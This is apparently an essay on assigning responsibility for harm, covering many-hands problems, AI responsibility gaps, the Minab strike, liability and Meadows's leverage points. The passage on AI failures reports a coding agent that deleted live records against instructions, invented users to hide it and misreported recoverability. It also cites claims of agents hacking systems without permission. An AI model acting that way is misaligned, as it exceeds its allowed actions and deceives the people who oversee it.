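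The line is hard to apply because it depends on what somebody was thinking. The nurse who skipped the scan to leave early will probably claim not to have thought it risky, and a manager may have no way to check. The model also gives staff a reason not to think about risk, since a nurse who has noticed that the two drugs look alike is worse off in an investigation than a colleague who never looked. And people in an organisation can sincerely come to see a dangerous practice as normal, as NASA's engineers did before Challenger, and then none of them would count as reckless.

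### Who draws the line, and with what hindsight?

Managers often decide which errors to punish, though they may have helped to cause them. Alaska Airlines promised its staff that it would generally not discipline people who took part in an error investigation. But it made an exception for a series of errors that showed a lack of care, judgement or professionalism. It defined a series as "anything over one" and let managers decide when the exception applied. An employee with one past mistake could reasonably hesitate to report another.

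At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, only the investigators know who filed a report. The investigators generally have to keep working as controllers, and may name the reporter to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence. An employer may then retrain a controller or take them off the job, but not as a punishment. In New Zealand, the aviation regulator tries to act only against recklessness. At the time of the GAIN guide, though, the country's law also covered carelessness, and the regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report.

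Peers know the work better than managers do, but may be too lenient. Wachter points out that a doctor reviewing another specialist is likely to be a colleague or a competitor. In a 2010 survey he cites, a third of the American doctors who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague admitted they hadn't reported that colleague.

Everyone who decides after an accident whether someone's conduct was blameworthy already knows the outcome. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows that it happened, can make an ordinary shortcut look like a conscious gamble. The crudest policies include no safeguard against this bias and base punishment on how bad the outcome was. If two nurses skip the same scan and only one patient dies, such a policy punishes only the nurse whose patient died, although both took the same risk.

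Wachter describes a real case that shows how hard it is to set hindsight aside. A 36-year-old man hit his head playing basketball and developed a severe headache. The doctor at his rural hospital, which had no scanner, twice asked a neurologist at a regional hospital to accept him. The neurologist refused both times, saying the first time that it sounded like harmless vertigo. The patient got worse, and another doctor at the regional hospital accepted him. A scan seemed normal. When the neurologist was telephoned at home that night, he said he would see the patient in the morning, but the patient died of a stroke before then.

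Wachter thinks the neurologist's refusal to come in looks like a personal failing. The diagnosis is hard to judge without knowing how many patients with the same symptoms and a normal scan turn out to be fine. But the decision not to examine the patient is easier to fault, because it looks poor even if we ignore how the case ended. A colleague had been asking for help for days, the patient was getting steadily worse, and the neurologist had never seen him.

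An investigator could test this by removing the ending from the file, mixing it with similar cases that turned out well, and asking other neurologists what they would have done. That would make Johnston's substitution test much more reliable, since the peers would not know which decisions had ended badly. Wachter and Pronovost's penalties largely avoid the problem because an inspector who sees a doctor skip the hand gel records it before anyone knows whether the patient will get an infection.

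## Who is answerable when no one person caused the harm

Blame for an oil spill or a mistaken air strike is harder to assign than blame for a doctor's failure to use hand gel, which an inspector can see. Investigators may find dozens of people who each did something slightly wrong, but nobody whose conduct comes close to accounting for the whole harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980.

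In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that it is unfair either to punish a few individuals or to hold only the organisation responsible. The individuals may have been unable to prevent the harm, and blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, whatever each of them did. He thinks investigators stop looking for responsible individuals too early. On the ordinary view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, and Thompson thinks the usual excuses are weaker than they sound.

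One excuse is that somebody else would have done the same. Suppose two managers each have the power to approve a risky oil well, and both sign. One signature is enough, so neither is necessary. If that excused one manager, it would excuse the other too, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other person's act.

This is consistent with Johnston's substitution test. The test may clear an engineer who missed a flaw in the well that careful colleagues would also have missed, but it doesn't clear a manager who knew about the flaw and signed anyway.

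Executives also plead ignorance. Thompson replies that they are answerable if they should have known that a drilling crew under pressure to finish quickly was likely to take shortcuts, even if they didn't foresee the particular shortcut it took. Officials who claim they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options.

Thompson thinks the individual faults may add up to much less than the harm, even after investigators have rejected every bad excuse. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick". In other work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where several people are responsible for different features of it. An investigator who finds no single culprit may have found fragmented responsibility rather than a void, in which case the investigator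 can still say who answers for which part.

### A duty to change the structure, without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that some injustices have no culprits worth looking for. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. She and her children may become homeless, though everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and some were kind to her.

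Young distinguishes liability for a past wrong from a shared duty to change an unjust structure. Liability applies to people whose wrongful acts caused a harm, such as a landlord who evicts a tenant illegally. If the housing market itself is unjust, the shared duty falls on everyone who takes part in it, including tenants, and implies no blame. They can fulfil it only by acting together, for example by campaigning for cheaper housing. How much each person should do depends on their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how much they would gain from changing it, and how easily they can organise.

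In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people who neglect a duty to help eventually deserve blame. For example, a city councillor who has a duty to help people like Sandy and does nothing for ten years has done something wrong.

A duty that falls on a whole city may also achieve little in practice. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, naming one safety lead worked better than making every AI agent responsible. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to watch for defects in the structure and correct them or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. Young's account explains why people who did nothing wrong may still owe something, but it is less useful for getting one of them to act.

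### Do learning machines leave nobody responsible?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines make the problem worse. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that keeps learning from experience follows rules that its maker didn't write and its operator can't check. So neither of them is responsible for some of its actions, and the machine can't be responsible either because it isn't a moral agent. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible.

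Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a case in which no one person seems to have caused the harm. An investor spent days building software with Replit's AI coding agent and wrote his restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage, and told him wrongly that he couldn't recover the data. Huang argues that people approve an agent's individual steps without approving where they lead, so the further a decision is from the result, the less it counts as authorisation.

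That is a good reason not to blame the investor for the deletion, but it doesn't mean nobody is answerable for it. Somebody built a product in which an agent could delete live data without a separate confirmation, and nobody needed to predict this particular deletion to see that some agent would eventually make a bad one. Thompson's reply to the ignorant executive also applies here.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, made a more general reply to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argued that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on the technology. A legal review quoted in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) found that courts and regulators consistently keep ultimate responsibility with human decision-makers. In *AI acts like an employee*, Collard (2026) recounts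 that Air Canada blamed its chatbot for giving a passenger false information about refunds and argued that the bot was a separate entity. A tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible.

Matthias is right about a narrower class of cases, in which everyone took reasonable care and a machine still caused a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. But ordinary machines and medicines sometimes cause such harm too, and the law can still decide who pays for it.

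If Johnson is right, the greater danger is that companies won't decide in advance who answers for what. A 2026 survey by the Wharton business school and the consultancy GBK Collective, which covered 1,416 leaders and employees of American companies (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026), suggests that many haven't. Managers disagreed about who answers when an AI agent makes a serious mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter chose the employee using the agent, who, like the operator in the Tempe crash, is the person nearest the machine. Another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10 per cent chose the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure.

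Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because the employee could answer for a careless instruction, the manager for not checking it, and the risk team for allowing the agent to act without approval. But Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* reports that when Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, asked senior executives the question, their most common answer was that they had never thought about it.

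How companies describe their AI agents may also affect how closely managers check their work. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and her team gave 1,261 managers documents with planted errors. The team told each manager that the documents came from an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. Across the 813 reliable responses, the label made little difference. But managers whose companies already treat AI as an employee checked Alex-3's work 16 per cent less intensively than the AI tool's. According to Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), Wiles believes that managers didn't see catching an AI employee's errors as their job. The effect appeared in only one group of managers, so somebody should repeat the experiment before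 companies rely on the result.

### Does a structural explanation excuse the people in charge?

The main objection to structural accounts is that a leader who presided over a disaster benefits when the system is blamed. Official inquiries show that this objection is serious.

The commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks chose not to blame individuals. One co-chair later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson objects that this choice also weakened the commission's structural findings. The commission complained in its report that information "was not shared" but didn't identify who had failed to share it, so a reader couldn't tell which job to redesign. An investigator who wants to change a structure has to know who decided what, and what else they could realistically have done, even if nobody will be punished.

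Inquiries can also seem to clear people whose conduct they never examined. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the Army's inquiry recommended no discipline, but also that only a different type of inquiry could have found misconduct. Officers told the Associated Press that two generals had gone ahead with using the port despite knowing it lacked drone defences. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the Army's report concluded "every effort" had gone into preventing deaths, and that bereaved relatives complained of a lack of accountability.

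The best reply to the objection is that people who can redesign a structure are responsible for its design, so a structural explanation shifts responsibility towards leaders. On this view, a chief executive who sets impossible deadlines is responsible for the shortcuts workers take to meet them. A leader who had no part in the immediate mistake may therefore be more at fault than the worker who made it.

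The reply works less well for inherited structures. The people who designed them may have retired or died, and the successors who know about a defect may not be the ones with the power to fix it. Thompson's overseers are meant to solve this, but they need both independence and inside knowledge, and the people who know an industry best usually come from it. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one American agency was responsible for both promoting and policing offshore drilling. The government later split the agency into three, which removed the conflict between the two tasks, but the new regulators still had to learn the business from people in it.

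Competition also makes it harder to assign responsibility. A company that pays for a safeguard its rivals don't adopt may lose customers without making the public much safer, and no single company can redesign the market. Each company is still answerable for what it can do alone, such as supporting a rule that would bind everyone, or at least not lobbying against one. Claims of having no choice also need checking. In September 2026, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. So at least one developer was able to stop for a while, whatever its rivals did.

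### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death counts differ, partly because some include only children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives 123 children, citing Bloomberg's report on an internal Pentagon investigation, and more than 150 people in all, citing a UN-backed fact-finding mission. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, gives 165 dead, and the headline of Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* gives 175.

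The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. Most of what is known about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and they may have had reasons to spread the blame in a particular way. Zee News relays their account of the old data in *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* and of staffing and time in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The last column below lists who could have prevented the strike at each stage, as inferred from these reports.

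| Stage | What reportedly happened | Reported by | Who could have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Satellite images showed walls between the school and a military compound, and later a football pitch and play markings | Zee News | Staff who maintained the target database, by checking old entries against new images |
| 2019 | An analyst recorded the changes in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Zee News | Managers of the two systems, by linking them |
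| Later years | Staff reviewed the building again, but nobody updated the database | Zee News | The reviewers and their supervisors |
| Before the war | The Pentagon cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and none of their members reviewed the site | Zee News | The leaders who ordered the cuts |
| Planning the assault | An order for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for checking targets | Hindustan Times | The president and senior commanders, by allowing more time or attacking fewer targets |
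| Choosing targets | Some staff expected Maven, an AI-assisted targeting system from the company Palantir, to flag outdated intelligence | Hindustan Times | Commanders, by giving a named person that job |

The analyst in 2019 knew that the site had changed but apparently had no control over the targeting database. The people who maintained the database could have corrected it but may never have seen the note. There is still no responsibility void, because some leaders were in charge of both systems. They may not have known about this school, but they had every reason to expect errors of this kind. In 1999, faulty intelligence led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, according to TRT World. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress afterwards that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were stretched too thin.

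The staff cuts provide stronger grounds for holding particular people answerable. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the civilian-protection teams by 90 per cent, and that their work included helping to list schools and other sites that the military mustn't strike. Newswav reports that the team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, went from ten people to one before a few positions returned. Anyone who cut these teams could foresee that fewer people would be looking for schools. We can't be sure that a full team would have caught this school, because the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and ten people dividing them equally would have had more than 100 each. But one person would have had them all, and the play markings were visible to anybody who looked at the images.

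Santoro traces the error to a Defense Intelligence Agency database and calls Minab a failure of data rather than of AI, since a human consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. That is true of someone who consulted nothing else, but the officials said that Maven helped compress hours of work on targets into minutes, and an analyst with hours might have opened a recent image. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, nothing in the reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Maven could have worked exactly as designed and still contributed to the strike by making the process faster and giving staff a reason to check less.

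Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting defects in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Some military staff evidently thought the software was checking for those defects. This gap in responsibility came from a failure to agree who would check, and had little to do with the unpredictable learning that worried Matthias. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that look for outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and a person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies.

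Others have called the conduct worse than a lapse. An unnamed official told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was "colossal negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the body that the mission reports to.

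At first, American leaders didn't accept that the missile was theirs, so they didn't offer a structural excuse. President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration still hadn't directly accepted blame or released the findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site. To divide responsibility fairly, outsiders would need to know who saw the warnings and who approved the target, and they can't check either without those findings.

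### Making someone pay without finding fault

A company that is strictly liable pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, whereas under the more common rule of negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove the harm and its cause, but nobody has to establish who inside the company should have known what.

This can change how a company works. Entrepreneur describes an American retailer whose AI agent sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours because of a mistake in its instructions. Suppose an agent makes ten such mistakes a year, each costing customers $50,000. Holding every message for an hour to check a sample would prevent eight of them and cost the company $100,000 a year. No other retailer does this, so a court is unlikely to find the company negligent for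 not doing it.

| Each year | Company pays under negligence | Company pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Without the delay | $0 | $500,000 |
| With the delay | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Under negligence the company has no financial reason to add the delay, even though it would save customers four times what it costs. Under strict liability the company would add the delay without any finding of fault. If the agent saved the company only $150,000 a year, strict liability would also make the company stop using it. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that negligence rules generally don't limit how much of a risky activity a company does, because a company that takes reasonable care doesn't have to pay for the remaining harm.

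Strict liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage and the developer could pay only $50 billion, the threat of paying would reflect a twentieth of the harm. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the limit of the policy. Companies would also have more reason to hide incidents, like the nurses on the ward that punished errors. And an AI vendor may use its contracts to pass the cost to its customers, who often can't change the model. (Some bills before Congress would make developers liable for certain harms.)

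Liability payments also come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court to act earlier. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with these dangers.

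The suit accuses the companies of knowingly acting unlawfully, rather than depending on strict liability, and uses their leaders' warnings as evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the complaint as alleging that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". It also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes from AI. The plaintiffs' statement in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* also cites incidents in which AI agents hacked private companies and got into government databases without permission.

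By Thompson's criteria, these warnings are good evidence that the leaders knew about the risk, so they could hardly plead ignorance after a disaster. The warnings are weaker evidence that any one leader could have removed the risk, since the others would continue if one company stopped. In October several of the leaders, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, said they supported an industry-wide slowdown. A court order binding all five companies would remove much of the excuse that rivals wouldn't follow, though developers in China could continue.

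## Leverage-point analysis: where to change a system

People who accept Young's shared duty to change an unjust structure still have to decide which part to change. Donella Meadows ranked the leverage points in a system, the places where a small change can have a large effect. She drafted the list during a meeting about the rules of world trade, published it with nine points in 1997, and expanded it to twelve in the 1999 revision, *Leverage Points*.

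*Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), available from Nonprofit Quarterly, opens with a story Jay Forrester liked to tell. He said that people in company after company knew intuitively where the leverage point was but pushed it in the wrong direction. The car dealer whose stock kept swinging makes this mistake when she tries to correct shortages faster.

### The twelve places

The table lists Meadows's leverage points from weakest to strongest, with her numbering. The examples come from an imaginary fishing port where the fleet keeps growing and the fish are running out.

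| Group | Place | Example in the port |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and physical layout | 12. Numbers, such as taxes and standards | Raise the tax on boat fuel by 5 per cent |
| | 11. Size of buffers | Leave enough fish in the sea to survive a bad breeding year |
| | 10. Physical stocks and flows | Open a blocked river so that fish can reach their breeding grounds |
| Delays and loops | 9. Length of delays | Count the fish every month instead of every three years |
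| | 8. Strength of balancing loops | Lower the catch limit automatically when the count falls |
| | 7. Strength of reinforcing loops | Make it harder to spend fishing profits on more boats |
| Information and rules | 6. Who gets what information | Publish every boat's catch |
| | 5. Rules | Ban fishing in the breeding season |
| | 4. Power to change the structure | Let the port's crews write and revise their own rules |
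| Goals and outlook | 3. Goals | Aim for a steady catch over 50 years, not the largest catch this year |
| | 2. The outlook behind the goals | Treat the fish as a shared living stock, not as free goods |
| | 1. Power to step outside any outlook | Remember that every such view is partial, and be ready to drop it |

Meadows ranked leverage points this way because those near the top largely determine the ones below. If the port's goal is the largest catch this year, its officials will choose rules and taxes that serve this goal and probably repeal a fuel tax that gets in the way. But she thought most political effort goes into numbers. She also warned that the higher a change is on the list, the more people resist it.

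### From a complaint to a proposal

Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, describe a modeller's work as building a structure that could produce the problem, understanding how it does so, and then improving it. Applied to the port, the procedure has five steps:

1. Pick the behaviour to change and describe it over time. "The captains are greedy" won't do. "The fleet has doubled in seven years and each boat's catch has halved" will.
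2. Map the stocks and loops. The port has a stock of fish and a stock of boats. Fish breed more fish. Boats earn profits, which buy more boats. Poor catches should eventually drive boats out of business, but owners with loans to repay keep fishing, so this balancing loop is slow.
3. Find the loop that dominates at the moment. For the fleet it is the profit loop, though bankruptcies may take over once fish are scarce. The map should also roughly reproduce the port's history when someone runs it from an earlier date. If it doesn't, the loop that dominates on paper may not be the one that dominates in the port.
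4. Propose changes at several places on the list, such as a fuel tax, published catches and a licence fee that rises with the size of the fleet.
5. Ask how people will get around each change. If the port limits the number of boats, owners will fit bigger engines and nets. If it limits each boat's catch, crews may throw small dead fish overboard to make room for large ones.

After the fifth step, the analyst often has to return to the fourth. If the port limits only the number of boats, owners will still spend their profits on other kinds of fishing power, so the port probably needs to limit the total catch as well.

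### A lower growth rate compared with a new loop

Suppose the port has 100 boats and the fleet grows by 10 per cent a year. It will reach 1,000 boats in about 24 years. Cutting growth to 8 per cent only delays this to about year 30.

Suppose the port instead charges a licence fee that rises with the size of the fleet. Growth starts at 10 per cent a year but falls by two percentage points for every 100 boats added. This balancing loop gets stronger as the fleet grows, and it stops growth at 600 boats.

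| Year | Boats at 10 per cent growth | Boats at 8 per cent growth | Boats with the rising fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 259 | 216 | 235 |
| 20 | 673 | 466 | 409 |
| 30 | 1,745 | 1,006 | 529 |
| 40 | 4,526 | 2,172 | 578 |

After ten years, the port has fewer boats with the lower growth rate than with the fee, so an official comparing the two policies then would choose the wrong one. The fee also depends on current information about the size of the fleet. If the port based it on the fleet's size ten years earlier, the fleet would pass 600 boats and reach about 890 in year 30 before shrinking. And if the fish can support only 300 boats, even a fee based on the current fleet will fail if it stops growth at 600.

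### Calculating leverage

An analyst can calculate some of this leverage by turning the map into a working mathematical model. The older method is eigenvalue elasticity analysis. An eigenvalue is a number that describes one pattern in a model's behaviour, such as how fast a stock grows or how quickly a swing dies away. Its elasticity is the percentage by which it changes when a loop becomes 1 per cent stronger.

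In the simplest model of the fleet, owners build new boats at a yearly rate $b$ and scrap old ones at a rate $s$, each as a share of the $B$ boats in the port. The only eigenvalue, $\lambda$, is the fleet's growth rate:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = (b-s)B, \qquad \lambda = b-s, \qquad E_b = \frac{b}{b-s}, \qquad E_s = -\frac{s}{b-s}$$

If owners build 12 per cent and scrap 2 per cent, the fleet grows by 10 per cent. The elasticities of the growth rate are 1.2 for building and −0.2 for scrapping, so reducing the building rate by 1 per cent cuts the growth rate by 1.2 per cent, six times as much as raising the scrapping rate by 1 per cent would.

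If owners scrap 11 per cent instead, the fleet grows by only 1 per cent a year, and the elasticities jump to 12 and −11. Cutting the building rate by a tenth, from 12 to 10.8 per cent, would then make the fleet shrink. In the faster-growing fleet, the same cut would only slow growth from 10 to 8.8 per cent.

This method is hard to use on realistic models. Schoenberg and colleagues note that current versions need equations that change smoothly, which rules out sudden switches such as a fishing season that closes once the catch reaches a limit. When Oliva applied the method to a model of service quality, he had to remove a stock and rewrite some equations, which changed the model's results.

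Their own method, Loops That Matter, uses only the values that an ordinary simulation produces. It gives every link from a cause $x$ to an effect $z$ a score:

$$LS(x \to z) = \left|\frac{\Delta_x z}{\Delta z}\right| \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\Delta_x z}{\Delta x}\right)$$

Here $\Delta z$ is how much $z$ changed over one time step, and $\Delta_x z$ is how much it would have changed if only $x$ had changed. If $x$ or $z$ didn't change, the score is zero. A loop's score is the product of the scores of all its links. A loop, or a group of loops, is dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change across all the model's stocks over the chosen period.

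When the fleet grows from 100 boats to 110, yearly building rises from 12 boats to 13.2 and scrapping from 2 to 2.2. The net increase rises by one boat, from 10 a year to 11. Building contributes 1.2 boats to this rise and scrapping contributes −0.2. The other links in this small model all score 1, so the building loop scores 1.2 and the scrapping loop −0.2. Ignoring signs, the building loop has 86 per cent of the total score and the scrapping loop has 14 per cent.

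The modelling program Stella Architect has included the method since 2020, according to *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure* (2020). But *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) acknowledges that the method can't be used to analyse a system in equilibrium, or behaviour that didn't occur in the simulation. Every loop would score zero in the first four weeks of the beer game, when nothing changed, although the players were already inclined to forget the beer they had on order.

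Large models also contain too many loops to score them all, so analysts have to select some. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020) counts 43,722,744 in *Urban Dynamics*, Forrester's 1969 model of a city. A bigger difficulty is that the model may be wrong. Forrester concluded from his that building subsidised low-income housing harms a city, including its poorer residents. Critics who doubted his assumptions couldn't have settled the dispute by calculating elasticities inside his model. Neither method can evaluate a new goal or outlook unless somebody has written it into the equations, so both apply mainly to the lower half of Meadows's list.

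### What happened when factories had to publish their emissions

Meadows's best-known example of an information flow is the Toxics Release Inventory. After a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the United States passed a law in 1986 requiring factories to report their toxic releases every year for publication. According to Meadows, the law set no limits or fines for the emissions, yet they fell by 40 per cent by 1990. One company cut its emissions by 90 per cent to get off a list of the ten worst polluters.

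Graham and Miller (2001) write in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* that neither the Environmental Protection Agency nor most environmental groups took much interest in the disclosure requirement, which looked weak beside pollution limits backed by penalties. They find that reported releases of chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by 37 per cent from 1988 to 1993 and by 46 per cent by 1999. The fall was large, but probably slower than Meadows believed.

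Some of the reported decline in chemical releases came from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. A factory that used 10,000 pounds or less of a listed chemical in a year usually didn't have to report it, so cutting its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 could remove its entire release from the data. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimates that such thresholds may explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If that were true of the whole country, releases that were reported to have fallen from 100 to 60 could really have fallen only to 76.

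Factories also reported their own emissions. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions didn't always appear in the readings. The first digits of the reported figures for lead and nitric acid had an unusual distribution, which suggests factories weren't reporting accurate estimates.

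But much of the fall in reported releases was probably real. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, cite an audit of plants that had reported large changes. Changes in the plants' practices and output explained over 90 per cent of the reductions. They also found that babies were born earlier and lighter in years when their county reported more releases. The link was stronger for chemicals thought to harm development than for other chemicals, and stronger for leaks near the ground than for smoke from tall stacks. This pattern would be hard to explain if the reports were mostly false.

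It is less clear how much of the real fall came from disclosure. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers have no earlier trend for comparison. Graham and Miller point out that the Clean Air Act of 1990 required new controls on toxic air emissions. They also found that three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 per cent of the national reduction in releases to surface water. One had closed, another was producing less because demand had fallen, and the third had installed equipment under a legal settlement.

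Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, concluded that toxic releases from oil refineries fell largely as a by-product of ordinary rules on other pollutants. Refineries were cleaner in states that had set their own targets for toxic releases. Bui thinks that if disclosure helped, it was most probably because state and local governments used the data to regulate.

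A later programme provides a better test because it exempted some plants. Since 2010, it has required American facilities that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions publicly. In *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, Muller (2024) reports that power plants above the cutoff reduced their emissions per unit of electricity by 7 per cent relative to plants below it. But where a company owned plants on both sides of the cutoff, emission rates at its exempt plants rose by 25 to 60 per cent.

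This is the kind of resistance that the procedure's fifth step is meant to catch, although it needn't cancel the benefit. Suppose a company has one plant emitting 500,000 tons and an exempt plant emitting 15,000. If each produces as much electricity as before, the large plant saves 35,000 tons and the small one adds between 3,750 and 9,000. The result would be worse if the company moved production to the exempt plant, or owned many like it. Some of the 7 per cent gap may also come from exempt plants getting dirtier instead of reporting plants getting cleaner. Muller recommends that disclosure rules cover as many facilities as possible. (AI laws that apply only above a size threshold may create a similar incentive.)

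The studies disagree about whether disclosure works through shareholders. Muller found the largest improvement, 14 per cent, at companies in the S&P 500 share index, and suggests that shareholders applied pressure. But Bui found no significant stock-market reaction to the disclosure of refineries' toxic releases, and Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that factories owned by private firms reduced their toxic releases faster than others. Shareholder pressure may therefore matter for carbon dioxide but not explain the reductions in toxic releases.

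Disclosure doesn't guarantee continued improvement either. Borst (2025), in *EPA*, reports that toxic releases rose by about 10 per cent between 2021 and 2023, though they were still 21 per cent below their level a decade earlier. A government can also stop the flow of information. Environmental Integrity Project's *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program* says the group published the 2024 figures itself when it was unclear whether the government would.

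### How far to trust the ranking

Meadows called her list tentative and said that every item had exceptions. She based it on long experience with models rather than a comparison of results. Reviewers in fields such as food, energy and public health have since sorted interventions by their place on the list, and tend to find most of them near the bottom. These reviews show where people intervene but don't measure how well the interventions work. Attempts to change a system's goals may be rare because people overlook the option, or because such attempts usually fail.

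A fair test would compare the results of spending the same money and effort at two places in the same system. The calculation for the port instead compares a small cut in growth with a fee that eventually stops growth. A cut from 10 per cent to zero would also have stopped growth, and sooner, though it only changes a number.

The experiments with AI agents come closer to a fair test, and their results don't fit Meadows's ranking neatly. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety was an attempt to change the system's goal. It worked less well than a rule that gave one agent authority over the rest. Meadows could reply that a stated goal isn't necessarily the real one, since she inferred a system's goal from what it does. But this reply makes her claim about goals harder to test, because anyone can say after a failure that the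 real goal never changed.

The categories also overlap, so two analysts could rank the same bill differently. Meadows lists taxes among the numbers at the bottom of her list, but gives pollution taxes as an example of strengthening a balancing loop, four places higher. Both placements are reasonable, because raising an existing tax from $40 a ton to $42 changes a number, while introducing the tax makes polluters pay for damage that previously cost them nothing.

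Numbers matter most near a threshold. When the fleet's building and scrapping rates were nearly equal, a small change in the building rate determined whether the fleet grew or shrank. Returning to the old production target in month 4 would have saved the imaginary plant caught in the capability trap, but returning in month 5 would not. Meadows agrees that a number gains leverage when it moves into a range that sets off something higher on her list. Her examples are interest rates and birth rates, which control how fast reinforcing loops run.

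The list is therefore more useful for prompting proposals than for scoring them. If a committee has proposed only changes to taxes and fines, it can use the list to notice that nobody has suggested publishing information or shortening a delay. To choose between proposals, the committee still needs to know how close the system is to a threshold and how people will respond.

### Changing individuals or changing the system

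Behavioural scientists have had a similar argument about public policy. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, contrast policies that try to improve individuals' choices within the existing system (the "i-frame") with policies that change the system itself (the "s-frame"). Showing households their neighbours' electricity use on their energy bills is an i-frame policy, while a carbon tax is an s-frame policy.

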